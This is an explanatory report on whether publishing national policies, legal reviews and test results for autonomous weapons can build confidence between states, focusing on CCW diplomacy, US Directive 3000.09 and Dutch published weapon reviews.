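# Publishing national policies on autonomous weapons as a confidence-building measure

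## What states and organisations proposed to publish

One proposed confidence-building measure is for governments to publish their rules for developing, approving and using autonomous weapons. In some versions they would also disclose how they test the weapons and review their legality. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Missile and anti-aircraft defences with automatic modes have existed for decades. Artificial intelligence now allows armed forces to automate similar decisions in weapons that move about and search for targets.

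States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention had 126 parties in 2024, and they decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 and later gave the group until 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument.

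International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct a legal review whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 lets each state choose its method and does not require states to publish the result, as Russia pointed out in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a collection of replies to a consultation by the Secretary-General.

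A confidence-building measure is a step that states take, jointly or unilaterally, to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding between them without limiting their weapons. Ioana Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), says the term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that act, 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable. The Vienna Document of 1990 provided for annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections.

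### Why a published rule might calm a rival

The European measures mostly covered things a neighbouring state could count. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document, for instance, capped how often a state could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. But autonomy depends mostly on software, so two drones of the same make can look identical on a runway even if only one needs an operator's approval to fire. Published policies are supposed to give outsiders information they cannot get by looking at the hardware.

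Suppose a state stations armed drones near a border, and the drones can find and strike radars by themselves. Planners on the other side who don't know the rules for their use have to guess, and a cautious planner may assume that the drones roam without limit and pick new targets without anyone's approval. If the first state has published its policy, the planners can read who must authorise a mission, which targets the drones may attack and whether they must shut down on leaving a set area.

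Knowing a rival's policy on autonomous weapons affects what planners ask their government to buy. Pakistan warned the Secretary-General that, without meaningful restraints, other states "may feel compelled to acquire such technology" to keep a strategic balance. A state that can rule out its worst assumption about a rival's weapons has less reason to acquire weapons to match.

Publishing a policy also affects how other governments act in a crisis. Pakistan wrote in its reply that autonomous weapons compress the time for decisions and remove the room to defuse a crisis. Suppose a drone crosses the border and destroys a radar. Planners already have the rule that the drone's owner published months earlier. If it requires drones to shut down outside their area, a malfunction becomes a plausible explanation, and an officer who wants to telephone before striking back has an argument for doing so.

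Publishing a rule also lets rivals, allies and the state's own parliament quote it back when the state's forces seem to depart from it. UNIDIR's experts told Puscas that governments have met stern political reactions when they abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary practices that others had come to expect, such as reporting on their own nuclear assets.

Every part of this reasoning assumes that the rival believes what it reads. A UN expert group on outer space, whose 2013 report Puscas draws on, proposed asking of any measure who carries it out and how, and who can confirm it and how. The first question is easy to answer for a published policy, since anyone can see whether the document is out. Confirming that a state follows the policy is much harder. An inspector can count tanks, but cannot watch every command post to see whether an officer approved a strike, so outsiders will mostly catch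 the breaches that end in a visible incident. Misplaced trust is also dangerous, because planners who believe the other side follows a rule it ignores could mistake a deliberate attack for an accident.

### Two versions of the idea in 2022

Proposals submitted to the expert group in 2022 already included a loose and a strict form of disclosure. Anand and Puscas (2023) summarise both in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

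In March 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed "Principles and Good Practices", which combined existing legal requirements with non-binding principles for the whole life of a weapon, from design to use. Each state would apply them through its own national system as it saw fit, and could choose to share its national policies and its experience of applying the rules. Anand and Puscas's summary mentions no timetable or set format for sharing. The United States had already published its own rules as Directive 3000.09.

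A draft Protocol VI to the CCW from July 2022 would require every party to report each year on its compliance "and other relevant matters" to the CCW's Implementation Support Unit, which serves as the treaty's secretariat. The unit would circulate the reports to all the parties before an annual conference. Anand and Puscas list eight sponsors: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina, in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, counted thirteen, and Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later.

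The strict version would give a foreign ministry more regular information, through a yearly report and a meeting at which to ask about it. But the ministry might learn less about doctrine, because a government could report fully on whether it has kept to the protocol's prohibitions and regulations while saying little about how its forces plan to use the weapons the protocol permits. The reports would go to the other parties, with no stated duty to make them public. The reporting duty would also bind only the states that joined, so its value to a worried neighbour depends on whether the countries building the weapons are among them.

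The United Kingdom submitted a separate paper in March 2022, proposing that the group commission a document of guidelines and best practices on how humanitarian law applies at each stage of a weapon's life. The document would record what states agree on rather than what each state does.

### The sessions of 2023 and 2024

The chair of the expert group put confidence-building measures on the indicative timetable for the session of 6–10 March 2023, and they were on the timetable again in March 2024. States gave the idea considerable general support but few details. Puscas found that governments with very different aims in Geneva had endorsed such measures, but that there had been no advanced multilateral discussion of what measures for artificial intelligence would look like or who would take part.

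The group agreed on one relevant passage in its 2023 report, which India quoted to the Secretary-General. There it encouraged states to exchange best practices voluntarily in connection with their duty to determine whether new weapons are lawful, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions". A government could cite that qualification to justify sharing almost nothing. But every party in the room agreed to the passage, which is true of few other proposals on autonomous weapons.

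### What states told the Secretary-General

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, and governments replied by late May 2024. The summary that opens the United Nations collection mentions sharing good practices on human control as a possible first step (paragraph 15). It repeats that no rule requires states to publicise the outcome of legal reviews, and adds that "several States" stressed the usefulness of voluntary exchanges about them (paragraph 38). It also includes suggestions that states could voluntarily share lessons from reducing risks (paragraph 86) and that transparency and confidence-building measures "could play a role" (paragraph 87). Except for the exchanges on legal reviews, the summary does not indicate how many governments supported these ideas. In his own conclusions, the Secretary-General calls for a treaty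 by 2026 and does not mention publication.

The individual replies show how thin the demand is. In alphabetical order from Argentina to the Republic of Moldova, the United Nations printed replies from 32 states writing on their own behalf. Four of them ask in their own words for an exchange of policies, legal reviews or related practices:

- **Canada** wants "voluntary exchange of information on legal reviews" of new weapons, and calls the sharing of good practices on human involvement a logical first step.
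- **France** wants a future CCW instrument to encourage its parties to exchange, voluntarily, best practices on the national measures with which they carry it out.
- **Italy** supports a consultative mechanism through which parties would share information and best practices on risk mitigation and legal reviews.
- **The Republic of Korea** favours sharing lessons on risk mitigation together with "information on national frameworks, strategies and policies" on autonomous weapons.

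Only Korea specifically mentions national policies. France and Italy tie the exchange to an instrument that does not yet exist, so their version could start only after a successful negotiation. None of the four proposes a schedule or asks governments to address the general public. Canada, Korea and Japan had all signed the six-state paper of 2022, but Japan's reply does not repeat the idea of sharing policies.

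Several other governments came close to proposing publication. Argentina called the exchange of best practices essential for weapons assessments, to close gaps in countries' technical ability to carry them out. Finland wanted a framework to guarantee transparency in testing and operation, but did not say to whom. India described transparency and confidence-building measures as "critical" but did not say what they should contain. Pakistan proposed a technical annex to a new protocol, which might include provisions on national policy, testing, weapons reviews and reporting. Russia said it did not object to a voluntary exchange of best practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality, but dismissed a universal mandatory mechanism for conducting the reviews as futile.

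The replies were also a small trial of the measure, because governments disclosed parts of their policies in them. Japan restated that it does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. The Netherlands published its working definition: a weapons system that, after activation, can select and apply force against a target without further human intervention. Germany's definition is far narrower. It covers systems that act outside human control and a responsible chain of command and can set their own objectives. It excludes the Patriot missile-defence system, which Germany classes as automatic even when it detects and engages targets by itself. If both governments promised never to field an autonomous weapon, the Dutch promise would rule out more systems than the German one.

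A foreign reader can learn little from a state's pledges without knowing its definitions. The Dutch reply also suggests that some policy stays internal. The foreign minister set out the basis of the policy in a letter to parliament in 2022, while the defence ministry was drafting additional "internal policies" on the same subject.

### Openness before a treaty, or after one

States in Geneva disagree mainly about how confidence-building measures should relate to a legally binding instrument. Puscas sets out the positions. The ten delegations behind the "Roadmap" of March 2022, which called for negotiations on a new protocol, insisted that such measures should not replace a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group made up mainly of developing countries, insisted on the same point. Pakistan went further in March 2023, arguing that transparency and confidence-building measures have meaning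 in the context of binding rules, which they complement but cannot replace.

One worry is that a government that does not want to be bound by a treaty can offer openness instead, take credit for it, and so reduce the political pressure for a treaty. Egypt raised a similar concern in 2024, when it insisted that guidelines for military artificial intelligence should not become a substitute for a binding prohibition. It blamed the expert group's slow progress on states that believe they can keep an absolute advantage.

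Pakistan's point concerns what a published policy means without a common rule on human control. A state could truthfully publish a policy that allows its weapons to fire on people without anyone's approval. Existing humanitarian law would still apply, but states disagree about what human control it requires. Readers would therefore learn something alarming and have no agreed standard for objecting to it.

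The United Kingdom took the opposite position at the March 2023 session. It said a treaty "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". It argued that such measures do not hinder a later treaty, and that states would need them to make one work. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and prioritise confidence-building measures, to create better conditions for later steps.

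The treaty's supporters have reason to be suspicious of voluntary exchange. Russia accepts it, but told the Secretary-General that it saw no convincing reason for any new limits on autonomous weapons. Because the CCW works by consensus, one such government can block a protocol while choosing how much information to share. But the British argument about need is hard to fault, since the treaty's supporters included annual reports and consultations in their own draft Protocol VI. Both camps want governments to share more information, but they disagree about whether sharing should wait for a rule.

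According to the UN summary, several states took a middle position: they thought voluntary initiatives useful for sharing best practices and building norms, but only as interim measures until treaty negotiations. New Zealand, which wants binding rules, supports non-binding guidelines and declarations as steps towards those rules or as tools for implementing them. The European history lends this position some support, since states there began with voluntary disclosure in 1975 and accepted verification in 1986. It is weaker evidence that disclosure leads to the limits on weapons that treaty supporters want.

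### How states scored the options

UNIDIR tried to find out which measures governments would accept. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups considered ten suggested measures, several of them in two variants. They scored each variant from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and for impact, meaning the positive effect they expected. Puscas reports the averages without the number of respondents, and cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. The measures concerned artificial intelligence in international security generally, with autonomous weapons as one part. The options closest to publishing or sharing policy scored as follows.

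| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices on writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Publish best practices and lessons from AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular exchanges between militaries on scenarios that could escalate, including ones with autonomous weapons | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Publish high-level information on how the state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |

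Delegates were most receptive to publishing a general national strategy, the commitment that reveals least about weapons. They were less receptive to publishing information on legal reviews, even though this option covered only an outline of the method, such as the steps and the department in charge, and no findings on any weapon. A companion option, to fund and train the experts who carry out reviews, scored higher on both measures, at 3.3 and 3.4. Puscas suggests that states may be willing to help others build up their reviews but less inclined to share information about their own.

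Of the five options in the table, delegates expected most from exchanges between militaries, which disclose information only to the other side's officers. In their written replies, governments also asked for exchange among states more than for publication. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because the scores differ by only a few tenths of a point and the number of respondents is unknown. None of the options dealt directly with publishing a national policy on autonomous weapons.

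The only measure solely about autonomous weapons, a code of conduct, scored 3.0 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Puscas suggests that some states may like the idea in principle but think that promoting it would weaken their own demand for a treaty. The same concern could lower the score of any voluntary measure on autonomous weapons, including the publication of national policies.

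## The United States' published directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had a public national policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, long enough to show what foreign readers can learn from one. The policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal defence department order that binds the armed services and the department's agencies, and anyone can download it.

### The version in force

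Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a full revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

President Trump has since ordered another rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required the department to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year afterwards. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so foreign governments have only the 2023 text and cannot be certain that US officers still follow it.

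Other U.S. decisions in 2026 changed the context of the directive but not its text, so a foreign planner who read only the directive would not learn of them. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March, the department took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that officials were working to set it up.

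### Which weapons count as autonomous

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator marks a ten-by-ten-kilometre box on a map, sets a two-hour limit and launches the drone. Its onboard software recognises armoured vehicles inside the box and attacks them without further human approval.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the Dutch one. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The operator chose a class of vehicle, so the munition is autonomous. The same munition would have been semi-autonomous if the operator had sent it after a particular column of tanks.

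A foreign government can therefore learn from the directive fairly exactly where the United States draws the line between autonomous weapons and others. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can call off the attack. But a munition's classification depends on how the army intends to use it, which the directive does not disclose and outsiders cannot observe.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to apply to homing missiles that find their target after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. But the US reply to the Secretary-General, in the United Nations collection of 2024, lists "lock-on-after-launch" weapons, along with the Patriot and Aegis air defences, among those that can select and engage targets. Selecting and engaging targets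 is the directive's own criterion for an autonomous weapon. A foreign reader would need to know the tactics to classify a given missile, and the directive does not contain them.

Software that runs outside the weapon is also difficult to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that programs which combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should count as weapon systems in their own right. Suppose the army moved the recognition software from the munition to a command post, where an officer approved its list of vehicles in a few seconds. The munition could then pass as semi-autonomous because an operator had nominally selected each target, even though the software would be doing much the same work as before.

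### The munition's path to approval

Weapons covered by the directive go through a senior review, on top of the ordinary purchasing process, unless they belong to one of four exempt groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage equipment ("materiel") only;
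- supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, to materiel.

The munition searches for vehicles to destroy, so none of the exemptions seems to fit. But the army could describe it as protection for a convoy of uncrewed trucks and let an operator supervise it. The exemption for defending vehicles with people aboard covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, has neither limit. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that the addition made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a four-legged robot. Foreign governments can read the exemption and see that possibility too. The department's purchasing guidance is supposed to make officials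 document each decision that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require them to publish the document.

If the munition is not exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary legal review. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology, so they can build and fly prototypes before this approval. A foreign intelligence service that photographs a test flight therefore cannot conclude that anyone has reviewed the weapon.

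The three officials also check the design against the directive's central standard, which is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this standard calls for broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so nobody has to approve each strike. For the munition, a commander's choice of the box, the two hours and the type of vehicle could be enough. A foreign government can therefore learn that an American officer may not have approved each attack, but not how large a box or how long a flight the department would consider appropriate.

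The directive is more specific about what happens when an attack does not go to plan. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time. If the weapon cannot stay within these limits, it must break off or get more input from the operator. If the munition hit a vehicle across a border, this rule would support the explanation that it had malfunctioned. But the other side would not know what area the operator had set, so it could not rule out that the commander had included the foreign vehicle on purpose.

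The department must then test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. For weapons with AI, testers also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms. If later software changes create a new operating state, the director of operational test and evaluation can order more testing.

The directive gives foreign readers no failure rate and sets no limit on how often a munition may mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and it leaves officials to work out the thresholds of risk and reliability. A rival might learn more from the department's 2026 budget request, which Liang reports would cut the office of operational testing by two-thirds. The proposed cut gives outsiders a reason to doubt that testing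 will be as rigorous as the directive requires.

Before the army can field the munition, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By this stage the department must have completed the legal review, trained the operators and demonstrated that the controls work. A later version needs a new review if, for example, its algorithms or intended targets "substantially differ" from those already approved. Outsiders cannot judge whether adding supply trucks to the munition's targets would count as a substantial difference, because they have not seen the scope of the original approval.

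Once the munition is fielded, the rules of engagement determine whether a commander may launch it near a village or only over open desert. The directive requires commanders to follow those rules but does not set them out. A foreign planner who has read the whole directive knows which questions the department has to ask about the munition, but not how the department answered them.

### Waivers and undisclosed reviews

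The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in the approvals. The public text does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. The department would have the best grounds for waiving the review in a crisis, when a rival would most want to know whether the review still applied.

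The 2023 version dropped the 2012 version's statement that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The review is still mandatory, because a separate paragraph requires the armed services to conduct one, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph. The clause does not cover the testing requirements either. But under a waiver, the three senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the legal review was complete before the munition reached the troops.

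Outsiders do not know whether the department has ever used this power. Breaking Defense (2023) offered two explanations for the apparent lack of reviews up to then: either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or the department had waived the review for any that did. The published directive is consistent with both, though the first would suggest restraint and the second the opposite. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed, were under review or would be reviewed.

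Official descriptions of the US arsenal have also become less informative. An earlier version of the Congressional Research Service primer said the United States was "not known to currently have" lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The March 2026 version says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing them. The change might reflect new weapons or just more cautious drafting.

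Secrecy plausibly serves a military purpose, because a list of approved weapons with their targets and operating areas would help an enemy deceive or avoid them. Confirming that a review had taken place, without naming the weapon or the result, would reveal much less, but the department has not done so.

### What Congress receives

Members of Congress can learn more than foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties that Congress has written into its annual defence laws:

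| Law for fiscal year | What the department must report |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the directive, within 30 days, with the reasons for it |
| 2025 | Each year until the end of 2029, the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2026 | Any waiver issued under the directive |

The first two reports go to the defence committees of Congress, and the third is a notification to Congress. The primer mentions no duty to publish any of them. A foreign government therefore knows that the department must report a waiver for the munition, but has no right to see the report.

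Defense Department officials have to explain waivers under the directive to legislators from both parties, which gives a foreign government some reason to believe the published text. Some of those legislators would object to a careless waiver, so quietly disregarding the directive is riskier. This helps a foreign government only if an objection becomes public.

Another reason to believe the directive is that it is written mainly for the department's own staff, who need accurate instructions to design, buy and test weapons. A false policy meant to reassure foreigners would also mislead those staff, unless the department secretly sent them a correction. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes such a correction easier to imagine, because it provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. No public information indicates whether the annex affects the directive.

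### Whether readers understood it

In its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, the United States said it publishes the directive and related AI policies to demonstrate its commitment to developing and using new technologies responsibly and to "encourage transparency internationally". It did not claim in the reply that publication has calmed a rival or prevented a misreading in a crisis. It also cited the directive and its working papers in Geneva to explain why it avoids the term "meaningful human control". The United States holds that machines should carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

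Even simple misreadings of the directive have often persisted despite its publication. In February 2021 Marc Pelini, a US Army colonel working on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, some leaders inside the department treated the directive's review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

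The 2023 revision was partly meant to clear up such confusion. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that handles requests for review, told Breaking Defense (*DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023) that the department wanted "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon". Some confusion remains. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still had to point out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. A few months later a defence official described the directive as keeping a human operator "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found that people still routinely confuse the directive's terms, and called for tighter definitions in the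 coming update.

These mistakes matter to a rival, which must decide whether to believe the text or the officers who apply it. An officer who thinks a human must approve every strike may hold back a munition that the policy permits. A rival's planner who relies on that officer's public remarks may be surprised when another commander uses the munition. Publication at least lets a careful reader check officers' remarks against the text, as CSIS did with the colonel's.

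It is harder to establish whether the directive led other states to publish their own rules. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom joined the United States in proposing draft articles in Geneva, which include measures for the development and use of autonomous weapons. The joint proposal shows agreement on some of the substance, but a rival cannot learn from it what each sponsor's own forces do. In its 2024 reply, the United Kingdom also kept the term "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

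Russia's reply shares some practical measures with the directive, such as limits on operating time and area and tests in realistic conditions. But Russia offers them as ways to exercise control and leaves the specific forms of control to each state. It would also define lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ammunition". If Russia counts loitering munitions as ammunition, its definition would exclude the weapon in the example, which the United States would send to three senior officials for review.

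### Loose wording and quick revision

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is, or who decides. It also criticised the change from "shall" to "will" in the sentence that sets the standard, since "shall" indicates a legal obligation. The change of verb may matter less than Human Rights Watch suggests, because the 2023 text still states that senior officials "must" approve the weapons it covers. The complaint about "appropriate" is harder to answer, because a rival cannot hold the department to a standard that the department may reinterpret for every weapon. A US government paper of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, defends the word as flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. A missile defence system with seconds to react does need different rules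 from a munition that searches for two hours.

The department can also change the directive without asking other countries. Defenders of publication can reply that a public rule at least makes changes visible, as the 2023 revision shows. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that an official presented the revision as a clarification and not a major change. But anyone who compares the two versions can find the new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and the altered waiver clause. The department also removed a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact with their operators. The definitions still imply much the same rule, since a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode. A worried government would still want to ask why the department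 removed the sentence.

The June 2026 order gave critics a chance to object before the text changed. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth within a week. He asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported on the letter three days later. Foreign governments could follow the dispute in the press, which they could not have done if the rule had been secret.

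Published changes to the directive can also unsettle the foreign governments that publication is meant to reassure. The first version lasted ten years, but the second was less than three and a half years old when Trump ordered its replacement, and the department must now review the directive annually. A foreign government that bases its purchases on the current text could find it out of date before the first deliveries arrive.

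A law would be harder to reverse than the directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into statute. The bill would also require weapons to allow for human supervision and intervention and to keep records of how they select targets. The House committee's version would direct the department to update the directive but leave it more discretion. Liang described the Senate provisions' passage as uncertain. If they become law, the department would need Congress's consent to abolish the review, but foreign governments would still not learn which weapons had passed it.

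## Making legal reviews and weapon tests public

Other governments cannot tell from a state's policy on autonomous weapons whether a particular weapon complies with it. The state could give them more information by publishing its legal review of the weapon and the test results. Governments have published both for some guided munitions, but apparently not for an autonomous weapon.

### What the lawyers examine

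The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said in its answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that US military lawyers first ask whether a weapon is meant to cause superfluous injury, is indiscriminate by nature, or belongs to a prohibited class, such as lasers designed to blind. If the weapon passes, they look for legal restrictions specific to its type. They mostly don't consider targeting, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on the facts of the particular operation.

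This approach suits an artillery shell, because a person chooses the target later. In the loitering munition described earlier, software makes part of that choice. The software's ability to tell a troop carrier from a bus may depend on the light, the dust and what people drive in the area, so a lawyer needs to know where and how the army will use the weapon. This need for context is one of the main difficulties of reviewing autonomous weapons, according to Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy.

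Another difficulty on their list is deciding which modifications require a new review. If engineers retrain the recognition software after approval, the munition may behave differently even though it looks the same. The US department told SIPRI only that a new review "may be warranted", depending on the extent of the change. The question could come up often in a war. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that the pace of front-line innovation in Ukraine strains US policy on reviews.

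States need not publish the outcome of a review, but international law may already require some of them to share the procedure. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross told a UN event in October 2024 that Article 84 of Additional Protocol I obliges parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024). On that reading, a party that has written its review procedure into a regulation must share that regulation with the other parties.

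### Publishing the procedure

A government can disclose how it conducts legal reviews, a summary of its findings on a named weapon, or an entire review. Several governments have disclosed their procedures. In its answers to SIPRI, the United States names the legal office responsible in each armed service and lists what that office must receive. A navy command, for example, must supply a full description of the weapon, the planned method of use, any test data, and a comparison of the weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers have already reviewed.

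A foreign reader can also find gaps in the US procedure. In 2017 the department required reviews of new weapons but had no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare. The reviewing lawyer could not single-handedly impose conditions on a weapon's use. The air force sent its most secret programmes to a different legal office. Some of this may have changed since, and the department advised readers to check whether newer rules had replaced its sources.

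The Netherlands published its legal review procedure in its official gazette, the Staatscourant, as the *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014). Under this decree, a committee advises the defence minister on whether acquiring, possessing or using a conventional weapon is compatible with international law, including law that is still developing. The committee can also give advice without being asked.

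In 2016 the United Kingdom published a booklet on its legal reviews of weapons, and in 2018 Australia described its own review process in a paper for the Geneva talks. Policies on assurance, the checks that show an AI system is dependable enough to use, are newer. The British defence ministry published a directive on dependable AI in November 2024. Outside the Western alliances, India's military leadership launched a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI in October 2024, with guidelines for the armed forces. UNIDIR gathers national policies on military AI in an online portal to support confidence-building, as the Geneva Internet Platform's *UNIDIR* describes.

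A government risks little by publishing a procedure, because the procedure reveals nothing about any weapon. The US department said it generally seeks to make this type of information public. Outsiders learn which office to question and what its lawyers should have examined, but not whether the lawyers had good information about the munition or what they concluded.

### Publishing a verdict

The shortest summary of a legal review that a state could publish is its verdict. In a 1920 history of its small-arms ammunition, which the US department cited to SIPRI, the US Army recorded that its lawyers had found new armour-piercing ammunition lawful. According to the history, pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured. The pilots evidently did not expect the Germans to agree with the American lawyers, and publishing only the verdict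 would have given the Germans no reason to agree.

A more useful summary of the loitering munition's legal review would include the conditions under which the lawyers found the weapon lawful. Suppose they had approved it only for use against armoured vehicles in open country, with a two-hour limit on each flight. A neighbouring state could then object if the munition appeared over a town. But the summary would also confirm that the weapon exists and indicate where the army is prepared to use it. US officials have so far declined even to say which weapons have been through the senior review.

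A published finding can also cause a government legal trouble later. In 1988 the US Army published a legal memorandum on lasers as antipersonnel weapons, in which its lawyers treated Sweden's failure to win support for a ban as an acknowledgement that such use was lawful. Seven years later, states adopted a CCW protocol against a narrower category, lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A government that publishes its reasoning may have to explain why it changed its mind, and other governments can quote the old reasoning to defend their own weapons.

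### Publishing the whole review

The Netherlands publishes entire reviews. Hans Boddens Hosang, head of international law at its defence ministry, gives the history in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024). Until 2019 the ministry treated its review committee's opinions as sensitive, although it was willing to share the committee's work with other governments. In 2020, after going through its old opinions, the committee advised the minister to release almost all of them, with redactions where necessary, and to publish new ones whenever possible. The published opinions are on the government's website in Dutch.

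One public legal review, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik's *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), concerns Excalibur, a 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself by satellite navigation. The working group compared it with ordinary shells. At maximum range, half of the ordinary shells land within about 260 metres of the aim point, compared with 5 to 20 metres for Excalibur. The group reasoned that greater accuracy makes it easier to spare civilians, and approved Excalibur on condition that other specialists assess health, safety and environmental risks.

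An outsider can follow the argument in the Werkgroep's Excalibur opinion from beginning to end and check the figures. But the opinion discloses almost nothing new about the shell, because its listed sources were two US government reports. It ends with a statement that it contains no classified or commercially confidential information. For its opinion on a guidance kit for artillery shells, the Werkgroep cited Wikipedia.

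Boddens Hosang gives three main grounds for withholding parts of an opinion: national security, relations with other states, and the commercial interests of manufacturers. A supplier's government may have restricted the technical data, for instance, or a company may want to protect its manufacturing process. Officials can black out such passages or put them in a classified annex. Members of parliament can sometimes read withheld documents in confidence. He concludes that the benefits of openness "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations".

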